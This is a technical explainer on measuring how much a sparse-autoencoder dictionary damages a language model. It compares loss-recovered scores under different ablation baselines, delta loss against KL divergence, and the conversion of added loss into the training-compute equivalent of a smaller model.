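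The proof also does not cover pass marks, such as a rule that accepts only dictionaries scoring at least 99 percent. In the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, this rule allows the loss to rise by 0.28 nats, so the gated dictionary that added 0.21 nats passes. At the MLP output of the same layer, the gap is only 0.045 nats, so the rule allows a rise of 0.00045. The best dictionary that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list for that site scored 93 percent and fails, although it added only 0.003 nats, about one seventieth as much as the one that passes.

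Averaging scores over sites can reverse a ranking, because the average score is 1 minus the average of Δ/G, which weights each site's delta loss Δ by 1/G. If the gap G is 10 nats in the residual stream and 0.3 nats at an MLP output, each nat lost at the MLP output counts about 33 times as much as a nat lost in the stream.

Suppose method A adds 0.2 nats of loss in the residual stream and 0.05 at the MLP output, and method B adds 0.5 and 0.03. With zero ablation, A scores 98 and 83.3 percent, an average of 90.7, and B scores 95 and 90, an average of 92.5, so B ranks first on average. Mean ablation lowers the residual-stream gap to 4 nats, and suppose it leaves the MLP gap at 0.3. A then scores 95 and 83.3 percent, an average of 89.2, and B scores 87.5 and 90, an average of 88.8. A now ranks first on average, although neither method's dictionaries have changed and the ranking at each site is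 the same.

Averages over models have the same weakness, because the gap varies as much between models as between sites. In the residual stream at layer 20, the gap is 8.5 nats for Pythia-2.8B and 17.0 nats for Gemma-7B, so the same increase in loss would lower an average over the two models twice as much if it occurred in Pythia.

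## Would mean, resampling or optimal ablation be a fairer baseline?

The invented dictionary scores 98 percent with zero ablation as the baseline. Mean ablation has a loss of 7.0 nats, which shrinks the gap to 4 nats and lowers the score to 1 − 0.2/4, or 95 percent. Optimal ablation, at 6.0 nats, lowers it to 1 − 0.2/3, or 93.3 percent. A fair baseline would be the loss of a model that has lost the information at the site and suffered no other damage. The ablation methods differ in how close they come to this, and a lower score does not by itself make a baseline fairer.

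### Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces the activation at a site with its average over a dataset. The activation on input x is μ + δ(x), where μ is this average and δ(x) is the deviation from it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Mean ablation therefore preserves whatever the site contributes equally on every text, which later layers may have learned to rely on.

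The very large, nearly constant activations that Delisle and Tan describe should therefore partly survive mean ablation, but how well depends on whether the evaluator averages over all positions together or each position separately. In Llama-3.1-8B these activations occur mainly at the first token, and leaving out that position cuts the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97 to 3 percent. Suppose such a value is 1,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, in texts of 128 tokens. A single average over all positions would replace every value with about 8, while a separate average for each position would give the right values. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7 percent without the first token, so separate averages may work less well there.

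Averaging by position can fail when prompts differ in length, because few prompts reach the last positions. If only one does, the average at its last token is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) averaged over 20,000 prompts of different lengths, so they used one pooled average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

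*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the mean over a batch of text as a baseline and calls it strictly stronger than zero, arguing that the mean already contains common features and lacks only fine-grained meaning. This understates how much information mean ablation removes from the residual stream. If every position holds the same vector, the later layers have no information about which text they are processing.

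Mean ablation also doesn't always give a lower loss than zero ablation. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the activation and error is measured as squared distance. Language models are far from linear, and in a nonlinear model the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. It may not resemble any real activation. If a site's activations are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) equally often, their mean is the zero vector, so mean and zero ablation are identical.

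Zero and mean ablation of individual components sometimes do similar damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance dropped by 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. This is little evidence about the residual stream, where the two could differ much more.

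Mean ablation doesn't remove the differences between sites either. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, notes that mean-ablating the residual stream raises the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer's output, so the fraction recovered by a residual-stream dictionary is still measured against a much larger increase in loss.

### Resampling ablation

Resampling ablation replaces each activation vector with the one the model produces at the same position in another, randomly chosen text. The replacements therefore have the normal size and variation of real activations.

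If the evaluator replaces the residual stream at every position with the stream from another text, the later layers compute exactly what they would have computed for that text. The loss then scores one text's predictions against another text's next tokens, which is essentially the randomized loss of causal scrubbing. This loss is the same at every layer, so all residual-stream sites in a model would share one zero point. By contrast, zero ablation gave four different losses at the four Gemma-7B layers in the earlier table, from 12.45 to 30.36 nats.

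The drawback is that the model makes confident predictions about the wrong text. Li and Janson distinguish between a replacement deleting information the model needs and inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model must tell two inputs apart and is certain of its answer to each. If it only lost the distinction, it should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it receives the other input's activation, it gives the right answer a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

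Real models are less certain than this, but resampling the whole stream should still give a higher loss than guessing from token frequencies. This is because the average of −ln q over many predictions q is never lower than −ln of the average prediction, and a well-calibrated model's average prediction is roughly the overall frequency of each token.

### Do the objections to zero and mean ablation apply to a scale?

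*Causal scrubbing* preferred resampling for testing claims that some component doesn't matter for a behaviour, and raised three objections to using zeros or means instead. Someone evaluating a dictionary makes no such claim about the site and only needs a loss to count as zero percent recovered, so the same objections may carry more or less weight.

One objection to zeros and means is that they push the model, in an unprincipled way, away from the activations it normally processes, though zeros are slightly more reasonable for a model trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. This also affects the fraction of loss recovered, because a large gap between the original and ablated loss makes every dictionary look good. Resampling only partly avoids the problem. If the evaluator resamples one MLP output, the vector is real, but the rest of the residual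 stream still comes from the original text, and the combination may never occur in normal use. Li and Janson argue that almost any change to an internal component has this effect, since the components of a model nearly determine one another.

The researchers also objected that mean ablation has unpredictable effects on measured performance. In their example, a model estimates a quantity and happens to give larger answers when one module is set to its mean. Even on inputs where the module is irrelevant, mean ablation makes the answers worse if they are usually too high, so that the module looks important, and improves them if they are usually too low. The same effect can distort the gap between ablated and original loss used to score a dictionary, and can even make it negative. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this at the attention output in layer 27 of Gemma-7B, where replacing the activations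 with their mean lowered the loss. The risk is greatest at sites with small gaps, where a small accidental effect is a large part of the denominator.

The remaining objection is that zeros and means remove variation that the model may depend on. The researchers imagine a model with three modules, trained with dropout, that normally uses the first two. When dropout switches off the second, the third takes over and the model does almost as well. Zeroing the second module therefore makes it look useless, whereas resampling its output significantly harms the model. This is a good reason to resample when testing an explanation, but zeroing is more sensible for setting a scale, because the model can do almost as well without the second module's information. The question doesn't arise in the residual stream, because nothing bypasses the stream that could take over.

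### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without a given component. They call a replacement a total ablation if it doesn't depend on the current input, as with zeros, means and resampled activations. Adding random noise to the activation isn't a total ablation, because some of the original remains. They measure the harm by the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's, which they call the ablation loss gap. Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with the constant vector that minimises this gap. For a fraction of loss recovered, the constant would instead minimise cross-entropy, as it does in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

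No total ablation can beat the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the activation on every input, and let a* be the constant with the lowest g. If a replacement A is random but independent of the input, its average loss is

E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

because an average is never below the smallest value. Optimal ablation therefore gives the smallest gap of any total ablation, and the lowest score to any dictionary that raises the loss. In the invented example, resampling could not have a loss below 6.0 nats. (The comparison must be like for like. Resampling puts a different vector at each position, so the constant must also be free to differ between positions, as it is in Li and Janson's experiments.)

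No formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They leave the first position unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every text. In *MIB*, the search runs for up to 1,000 steps with 20 examples each, checks the loss on separate data every 50 steps, and stops early after 150 steps without improvement. It may find a constant slightly worse than the best one, which would make the gap a little too large and the score a little too high. The added computation is modest because one search per site serves every dictionary trained there.

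Li and Janson compared the ablations in GPT-2 small on prompts in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn.

| Ablation | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
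| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

Resampling did almost as much damage as zeroing. The best constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements, so Li and Janson attribute any increase in loss beyond that under optimal ablation to spoofing. For the median component, this excess is 89 percent of the loss increase under zero ablation. If the same ratio held where a dictionary is spliced in, a score of 98 percent under zero ablation would become 82 percent under optimal ablation, and 99 percent would become 91 percent.

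Li and Janson also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the activations from the same prompt with different names and so changes little except the information the task needs. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero ablation. When comparing sites, dividing by the loss gap makes sense only if the gap tracks how much useful information passes through each site. On this evidence, the gap from zero ablation tracks it poorly and the gap from optimal ablation much better, although the components were single heads and MLP layers on one narrow task. Li and Janson also concede that a component may carry information so exact that no constant can represent "unknown", in which case some spoofing remains.

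### How far can the score fall in the residual stream?

Papers on dictionaries tend to use only one baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* zeroes the residual stream and *Feature Starvation* uses a batch mean, so 95 percent in one is not equivalent to 95 percent in the other. Published zero-ablation results can still be used to estimate how much a score could change under another baseline, because no total ablation of the stream can bring the loss below the entropy of the token frequencies, roughly 7.6 nats for Pythia's vocabulary and 8.5 for Gemma's. Using this entropy as the zero point gives the lowest score that any total ablation of the stream could produce. The dictionaries below are from Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

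| Residual-stream site | Dictionary | Delta loss (nats) | Score with zero ablation | Lowest possible score (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 13 | Standard | 0.90 | 96.8% | 85% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 13 | Gated | 0.21 | 99.25% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | Standard | 0.49 | 97.2% | 92% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | Gated | 0.25 | 98.5% | 96% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 20 | Gated | 0.34 | 96.1% | 94% |
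| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28 | Standard | 0.66 | 97.4% | 88% |

The scores fall by 2 to 12 points, and the two dictionaries that add the most loss fall furthest. In Pythia-2.8B, the layer 28 dictionary scores higher than the layer 20 dictionary under zero ablation, but lower with a shared zero point, because the layer 20 dictionary adds about half as much loss. Actual optimal ablation might give somewhat higher scores than these, since there may be no constant that makes the later layers output the token frequencies exactly.

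(The invented losses of 6.0 and 7.0 nats are below both entropies. In the residual stream, they would be possible only on text with a less varied vocabulary.)

### Token counts and smaller models as the zero point

The token-frequency loss can also serve as the baseline, without any ablation. It takes only a count of tokens, and it is the same for every site. But it is too coarse to be useful for single layers. Zeroing the MLP output in layer 13 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by just 0.045 nats, so on a scale of about 6 nats, deleting that output would score 99 percent.

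A word-pair baseline predicts each token from the one before it, using counts of which tokens follow which. The evaluator has to reserve some probability for pairs missing from the counts, or a single new pair would make the loss infinite. This prediction depends on the text, so the proof about constants doesn't apply, and the baseline's loss can be lower than that of any total ablation of the stream. A dictionary that preserved only the identity of the current token would score about 0 percent. If pair counts gave a loss of 5.0 nats in the invented example, the dictionary in that example would score 90 percent.

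A small language model would be an even stricter baseline. ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) considered this idea in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a LessWrong dialogue, while debating how to judge explanations of parts of a model. One way is to replace a component with code that follows the explanation and measure how much loss this recovers compared with mean ablation. One participant objected that such scores can be very high even if the explanation covers nothing that makes the model clever, because GPT-2 small's loss is already most of the way from that of mean ablation to that of GPT-4. Another conceded that basic syntax accounts for a lot of the loss and that mean ablation may destroy it, but thought the two models could still differ greatly on specific, narrow prompts.

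Scores relative to mean ablation are not always high. For an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying of earlier words, a participant cited scores of 77 percent for one explanation and 30 to 40 percent for a more specific one. Each score is a share of that head's contribution, so the basic syntax that the rest of the model handles does not inflate it.

The dialogue then turned to scoring explanations by the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that they account for. The reply in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was that this is "just a rescaling" of the difference between GPT-4 and token frequencies, and that the open question is still how high the percentage must be. (One participant's unchecked guess was that anything below about 98 percent, measured from token or pair frequencies, would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.)

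The algebra supports the reply. If a dictionary scores S with a gap of G, its score with another gap G′ is

S′ = 1 − (1 − S) × G/G′

In the invented example, optimal ablation has a gap of 3 nats and gives a score of 93.3 percent. If the zero point is instead a smaller model with a loss of 3.5 nats, the gap falls to 0.5 nats and the score to 60 percent. A smaller model with a loss of 3.25 nats would give 20 percent, and one with a loss of 3.1 nats would give −100 percent. The evaluator can get almost any score for the same dictionary by choosing a different small model.

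With a small model as the baseline, a score of 0 percent at least means that the spliced model predicts no better than the small one. But both models must split text into the same tokens, or their average losses per token are not comparable.

Rescaling also can't show which predictions got worse. One participant in the dialogue argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lies in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. A dictionary that raises GPT-4's loss by 0.2 nats in those places gets the same score as one that raises it by 0.2 nats on common phrases, whichever baseline the evaluator picks.

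## What do the loss increase in nats and the KL divergence show?

An evaluator who reports the delta loss itself, the spliced loss minus the clean loss, does not have to choose a baseline. The number also has a plain reading. If C is the clean loss and Δ the delta loss, splicing multiplies the model's perplexity by

e^(C + Δ) / e^C = e^Δ

The invented dictionary's delta loss of 0.2 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.22. When the delta loss is small, the percentage rise in perplexity is slightly more than 100 times the delta loss in nats.

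Another way to picture 0.2 nats is through compression, because a program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bytes. In the invented example, a 1,000-token passage would take about 541 bytes with the original model and about 577 with the spliced one.

Delta loss is an average, so it doesn't show how the increase is spread across tokens. A value of 0.2 nats could mean that the loss rises by 0.2 nats on every token, or that it rises by 2 nats on one token in ten and stays the same on the rest. A rise of 2 nats cuts the probability of the correct token to about a seventh of what it was.

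Delisle and Tan trained a dictionary for GPT-2 small after leaving out activations with more than ten times the median norm. On the remaining tokens, its reconstructions were about as accurate as a standard dictionary's. But when they spliced it in at every token, the loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for the standard dictionary. Errors on a few extreme activations raised the average loss by about 1.2 nats, probably in part because many later tokens attend to the tokens with those activations.

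### How large are delta losses in practice?

Delisle and Tan also measured delta losses for nine models under the same conditions. They spliced each dictionary into the residual stream in the middle of each model, allowed at most 64 active features per token, and averaged over about 18,000 next-token predictions on Wikipedia text. Most of the models' names include the parameter count in millions (M) or billions (B).

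| Model | Clean loss (nats) | Delta loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% |

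The invented dictionary's 0.2 nats would be among the higher values here. Each row comes from a single dictionary, so differences of a few thousandths of a nat between models probably mean little.

The Gemma-2-9B dictionary adds less loss than the Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary, even though it leaves 6.7 percent of the variance unexplained, about 180 times the share that the Qwen dictionary leaves. The Qwen dictionary's explained variance is nearly perfect because of the one dominant direction, so the figure barely reflects the third of the remaining variance that the dictionary misses.

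That missing third matters for prediction. Delisle and Tan trained another Qwen dictionary on activations without the dominant direction, then added the exact value of that direction back to the dictionary's output. The unexplained share of the remaining variance fell from 33 to 22 percent, and the delta loss fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. The method stores one extra number per token, but a version with one fewer active feature kept almost all of the improvement in reconstruction. In the other eight models, the same change reduced the delta loss by 0.6 to 10.6 percent.

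### How Google DeepMind reports the loss increase

The gated autoencoder researchers reported the fraction of loss recovered, but several of them soon switched to delta loss. Later in 2024, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which gives each feature its own threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The paper's main measure of reconstruction quality is delta loss, computed on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each, excluding special tokens such as padding. Its secondary measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation.

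Rajamanoharan et al. (2024) trained dictionaries on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They plotted delta loss, the increase in the model's loss when a dictionary is spliced in, against the number of active features. JumpReLU dictionaries matched or beat gated and TopK ones at any given number of active features. The plots are in nats, so readers can see how much the loss actually increased.

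*Gemma Scope* uses the loss increase to compare dictionaries with transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Both replace the same MLP output, so their loss increases are directly comparable. At the same number of active features, the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the loss more than the dictionaries did. This is unsurprising because a dictionary receives the vector it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to approximate the layer's computation. The researchers' possible explanations included Gemma 2's type of MLP layer and implementation errors.

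*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, uses delta loss and the fraction of variance unexplained as joint primary measures. As in the first release, dictionaries for the residual stream had consistently higher delta losses than those for MLP or attention outputs, although the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same at every kind of site. A small relative error in the whole residual stream can raise the loss more than the same relative error in one layer's contribution to it.

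### What does the KL divergence add?

Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. If p(t) is the original model's probability for token t at some position, and q(t) is the spliced model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. The evaluator averages this over positions. The result is in nats, is never negative, and is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. The order of p and q matters. In this order, the measure gives most weight to tokens that the original model considered likely, and it becomes very large if the spliced model nearly rules one of them out.

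Pinsker's inequality implies that if the average KL divergence is K nats, the splice moves on average at most √(K/2) of the probability from some tokens to others. This limit is about 32 percentage points for 0.2 nats and about 7 for 0.01 nats.

To see how the two measures are related, let r(t) be the true frequency with which token t follows the text so far. At each position, the expected delta loss is

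Δ = Σ r(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

This is the same sum as for the KL divergence, except that the weights are the true frequencies instead of the original model's predictions. Subtracting one from the other gives

Δ − KL = Σ [r(t) − p(t)] ln [p(t) / q(t)]

The evaluator observes only the token that came next, not r, but over many positions the average log ratio for the observed tokens approaches the average of Δ. Delta loss and the KL divergence therefore agree in expectation if the original model's predictions match the data exactly. They can also agree if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the changes the splice makes. Otherwise, delta loss can be higher or lower than the KL divergence.

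Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. At some position the original model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The log ratios ln(p/q) are 0.288, −0.693 and −0.693, so the KL divergence is

0.8 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.092 nats

The delta loss depends on how often each token really follows:

| True frequencies of A, B and C | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Delta loss | KL divergence |
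|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.263 | 1.060 | −0.203 | 0.092 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.639 | 0.731 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0.288 | 0.092 |

The splice changes the model's predictions in the same way in all three rows. In the first row, the original model is overconfident about A. Splicing makes it less confident and brings its predictions closer to the data, so the loss falls. The difference term is −0.3 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about −0.294, and adding it to the KL divergence of 0.092 gives a delta loss of about −0.203. In the second row, the original model's predictions match the data, so delta loss equals the KL divergence. In the last row, A always follows, so any loss of confidence in A raises the loss, and delta loss is about three times the KL divergence.

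### Why people take the two measures to be the same

In an online discussion of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one researcher asked whether the change in cross-entropy was equivalent to the KL divergence between the spliced and original models. Another first thought they were subtly different, but then accepted an argument that they were identical. The argument was that the training data give probability 1 to the actual next token and 0 to all others, which simplifies the cross-entropy formula.

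The simplification is correct, but it leads to a different KL divergence. If y is the distribution that puts all its probability on the actual next token, then the spliced model's loss equals KL(y‖q) and the clean loss equals KL(y‖p). Delta loss is therefore

Δ = KL(y‖q) − KL(y‖p)

The loss increase measures how much further the spliced model is from the data than the original model was. It is a difference between two KL divergences, so it can be negative, unlike KL(p‖q), the divergence between the two models.

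The distinction disappears in expectation on text sampled from the original model with its probabilities unaltered, because r then equals p at every position. Ordinary web text does not meet this condition, since even a very good model's predictions differ from the true frequencies.

### Does prediction suffer, or does behaviour change?

Delta loss is the right measure of whether the spliced model still predicts text well, but the KL divergence is a better measure of whether it still behaves like the original. Researchers who study a model's internals usually want to understand the model as it is, including its mistakes. If the original model confidently gives a wrong answer and the dictionary leaves out whatever caused it, the loss falls, but the dictionary is no longer a good guide to that mistake.

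Splicing in the dictionary for the attention output in layer 27 of Gemma-7B lowered the loss by about 0.15 nats, so the fraction of loss recovered was 127 percent. The loss could only change because the model's predictions changed, so the KL divergence must be above zero. The change would therefore appear as a departure from the original model in the KL divergence, although it appeared as an improvement in the percentage.

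The KL divergence also has a practical advantage, since computing it doesn't require the actual next token. An evaluator can compute it on any text, including conversations with an instruction-tuned model, which isn't trained only to predict what people write. Its drawback is that it also penalises changes in behaviour that may just be noise, which is why the causal scrubbing researchers preferred average loss.

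Delta loss can also be noisier, because it depends on which token happened to follow and because decreases at some positions cancel increases at others. Delisle and Tan provide some indirect evidence of this. They took ten GPT-2 dictionaries with different random initializations and ranked each dictionary's features twice, once by how setting the feature to zero affected the loss and once by the resulting KL divergence from the unmodified model. They then checked how many of the top 50 features in one dictionary had a close match in another.

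For standard dictionaries, only 5.5 percent of features were matched under the loss ranking and 4.9 percent under KL. When the dictionaries bypassed the dominant direction, the figures rose to 65 percent under the loss ranking and 77 percent under KL, and the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. We would expect this result if the KL ranking contained less noise, although a feature that reappears in other dictionaries isn't necessarily more important to the model. The poor results for standard dictionaries show that switching to KL does not by itself fix a problem with the dictionary.

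Researchers sometimes train on the KL divergence as well. McDougall and colleagues first trained their dictionaries on squared error and then fine-tuned a few of them to minimise

(E + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

where E is the squared error and β sets the importance of the KL term. The factor α is E/KL. The training procedure recalculates it as training proceeds but treats it as a constant when computing each update. As a result, reducing KL by 1 percent counts β times as much as reducing squared error by 1 percent, whatever the size of either. For dictionaries trained this way, a low KL divergence shows that the training worked, but it is no longer an independent check on the reconstruction.

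### When does squared error predict both measures?

Computing either measure requires running the rest of the language model, so it would be convenient if squared error could stand in for both. The power law that Gao and colleagues found for delta loss, with the number of active features fixed and only the dictionary's size varying, holds for the KL divergence too. If E is the squared error, then

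damage ≈ a × E^b

where a and b are constants that differ between the two measures. Under a power law, each halving of the squared error reduces the damage by the same proportion.

Such a relation is plausible for small errors. If e is the reconstruction error at one position, the KL divergence is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction. If a larger dictionary makes the errors smaller but leaves their directions much the same, the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to the squared error, and b is 1. If the directions also change with dictionary size, b can differ from 1. Delta loss also has a term that is linear in the error. This term can be positive or negative, but it averages out if the errors are unrelated to the direction in which the loss increases.

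The relation broke when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active features after training. A TopK dictionary learns to reconstruct activations with a set number of features, k. Allowing it slightly more than k at test time lowered the squared error a little further, but allowing many more raised it substantially. The effect on the model's loss was more muted, so squared error exaggerated the harm. The extra errors may have lain mostly in directions to which later layers are less sensitive. (Training with two values of k at once largely solved the reconstruction problem, at the cost of slightly worse results at the original k.)

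Another of their experiments suggests why different kinds of dictionary don't follow a single curve. They kept each dictionary's choice of active features but recalculated the activation strengths to minimise squared error. This improved both the squared error and the loss but closed only part of the gap between dictionaries with ReLU and TopK encoders. The rest of the gap must come from which features the dictionaries learn and which ones they activate.

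### Equal losses in unequal models

Some interpretability researchers argue that neither delta loss nor KL divergence has the right scale for comparing models of different strength, because the same number of nats probably means far more lost structure in a stronger model. Destroying 95 percent of GPT-2's circuits, the groups of components that together carry out particular tasks, might change its predictions a great deal. If the same happened to GPT-4, the remaining 5 percent might still be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. Both measures average over all positions, so they would mostly reflect those common predictions.

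Apparently no one has tested the thought experiment directly, but the Pythia results from Delisle and Tan support a related point about prediction. The models use the same vocabulary and were evaluated on the same number of predictions, so their losses are comparable. Pythia-160M's clean loss is 0.59 nats lower than Pythia-70M's. Pythia-6.9B is nearly five times as large as Pythia-1.4B, but its clean loss is only 0.22 nats lower. A dictionary that added 0.2 nats would therefore remove about a third of the 160M model's advantage over the next smaller model in the table, and about 90 percent of the 6.9B model's.

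Splicing in the dictionary trained for Pythia-6.9B added 0.238 nats to the model's loss. This raised it to 3.205 nats, slightly worse than the 3.190 nats of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. The difference is too small to trust from one dictionary, but the splice removed roughly all of the larger model's advantage over the smaller one. Neither the 27 percent rise in perplexity nor a KL divergence would show this.

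The objection affects any claim that a given number of nats is small, because that depends on how hard it was to reduce the model's loss by that amount in training. Researchers have tried to express this difficulty as training compute. Delta loss can still be used to compare dictionaries at one site in one model, where a lower value means better prediction.

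## How is a spliced loss converted into the training compute of a smaller model?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a transformer, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A dictionary's compute-equivalent is the fraction of the original model's training compute needed to train a model to the spliced loss. If the compute-equivalent is 10 percent, the large model with the dictionary in place predicts text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute.

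No ablation baseline enters this calculation. The evaluator needs to know instead how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

### From 90 percent of the bits to a "compute efficiency hit"

In the August 2023 comments on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, ryan_greenblatt, a participant in the dialogue about small models as baselines, described very ambitious success in interpretability. Someone could pick a part of a model at random and almost always come to understand it very well, which he defined as accounting for 90 percent of the "bits of optimization" that training had put into that part. Roughly, someone who understood a whole model this well could build one that works as well as the original would have with 90 percent of its training compute. He guessed that this meant explaining well above 99 percent of the loss.

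His standard concerned human understanding, but the same conversion works for a dictionary's reconstructions. Leo Gao proposed this use in April 2024, in a comment on the forum post where Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced gated autoencoders. He suggested that "the equivalent compute efficiency hit" might be a more natural measure, in the same comment as his guess about GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Arthur Conmy, one of the gated autoencoder researchers, took this to mean how much less compute would be enough to train a different model to the spliced loss. He expected the measure to be useful but resource-intensive, because the evaluator has to know something about smaller models as well as the dictionary. Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model series already include them. Neel Nanda, another of the researchers, liked the idea but thought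 it would be "a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough".

Gao's answer and Nanda's worry suggest different ways to do the conversion. An evaluator can compare the spliced loss with the losses of actual smaller models, or use a formula that relates loss to compute.

### Comparing the spliced loss with a family of models

The comparison needs a family of models that share a tokenizer, training data and training recipe, and whose training compute is known. The evaluator then works through these steps:

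1. Run every unmodified model in the family on the evaluation text and record its loss.
2. Splice the dictionary into the large model and measure the loss on the same text, with the same context length.
3. Find the two models whose losses lie just above and just below the spliced loss.
4. Interpolate between their amounts of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to estimate how much would give exactly the spliced loss.
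5. Divide the result by the large model's compute.

The invented model has a clean loss of 3.0 nats. Suppose a smaller, related model was trained with a tenth of the compute and has a loss of 3.206 nats. The spliced loss of 3.2 nats is 97 percent of the way from the larger model's loss to the smaller model's, so the compute-equivalent is 10^(−0.97), or about 11 percent of the larger model's training compute.

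The estimate depends on how closely the models in the family are spaced in compute. If the only smaller model had used a hundredth of the compute and had a loss of 3.498 nats, the same interpolation would give 16 percent. Each further cut in compute raises the loss by more than the last, so a straight line between two distant models makes the dictionary look better than it is.

The Pythia models are a convenient set of real models for this conversion because they all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameter count. With Delisle and Tan's dictionary spliced in, Pythia-6.9B had a slightly higher loss than the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. Interpolating between Pythia-1.4B and the next smaller model in their table gives a compute-equivalent of about 19 percent of Pythia-6.9B's training compute.

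A Pythia model with 19 percent of the parameters, about 1.3 billion, would have the same loss as the spliced model, so the dictionary's parameter-equivalent is also 19 percent. The compute and parameter fractions are equal only because every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens.

### Inverting a scaling law

If the evaluator has no suitable family, or the spliced loss falls in a wide gap between two models, a scaling law can do the same job. As compute C grows, the loss of well-trained language models falls roughly as

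L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants and E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute went into training. A floor exists because text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model would lose something on each token, as Gao and colleagues point out.

Let R be the original model's reducible loss, the part above the floor. Then

R = L − E = aC^(−b)

Now let C′ be the compute that would train a model to the spliced loss, which is higher by Δ:

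R + Δ = aC′^(−b)

Dividing this equation by the previous one removes a:

1 + Δ/R = (C′/C)^(−b)

Raising both sides to the power −1/b gives the compute-equivalent:

C′/C = (1 + Δ/R)^(−1/b)

The formula also doesn't include the original model's training compute, so the evaluator can calculate the fraction for a model whose training budget is secret. It still requires the clean loss, the delta loss, the floor and the exponent b.

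In the running example, assume b is 0.15 and the floor is 2.5 nats. The reducible loss is then 0.5 nats, Δ/R is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the compute-equivalent is 1.4^(−6.67), about 11 percent. If the floor is 2.0 nats instead, with the same dictionary and the same two measured losses, the reducible loss is 1 nat and the compute-equivalent is 1.2^(−6.67), about 30 percent.

| Assumed floor (nats) | b = 0.10 | b = 0.15 | b = 0.20 |
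|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| 1.69 | 24% | 39% | 49% |

Halving the training compute raises the loss by R × (2^b − 1), where R is the loss above the floor. With b at 0.15, the first halving adds 0.055 nats if the floor is 2.5 and 0.11 nats if it is 2.0. The 0.2 nats added by the dictionary therefore equals the effect of a little over three halvings with the higher floor, and fewer than two with the lower one.

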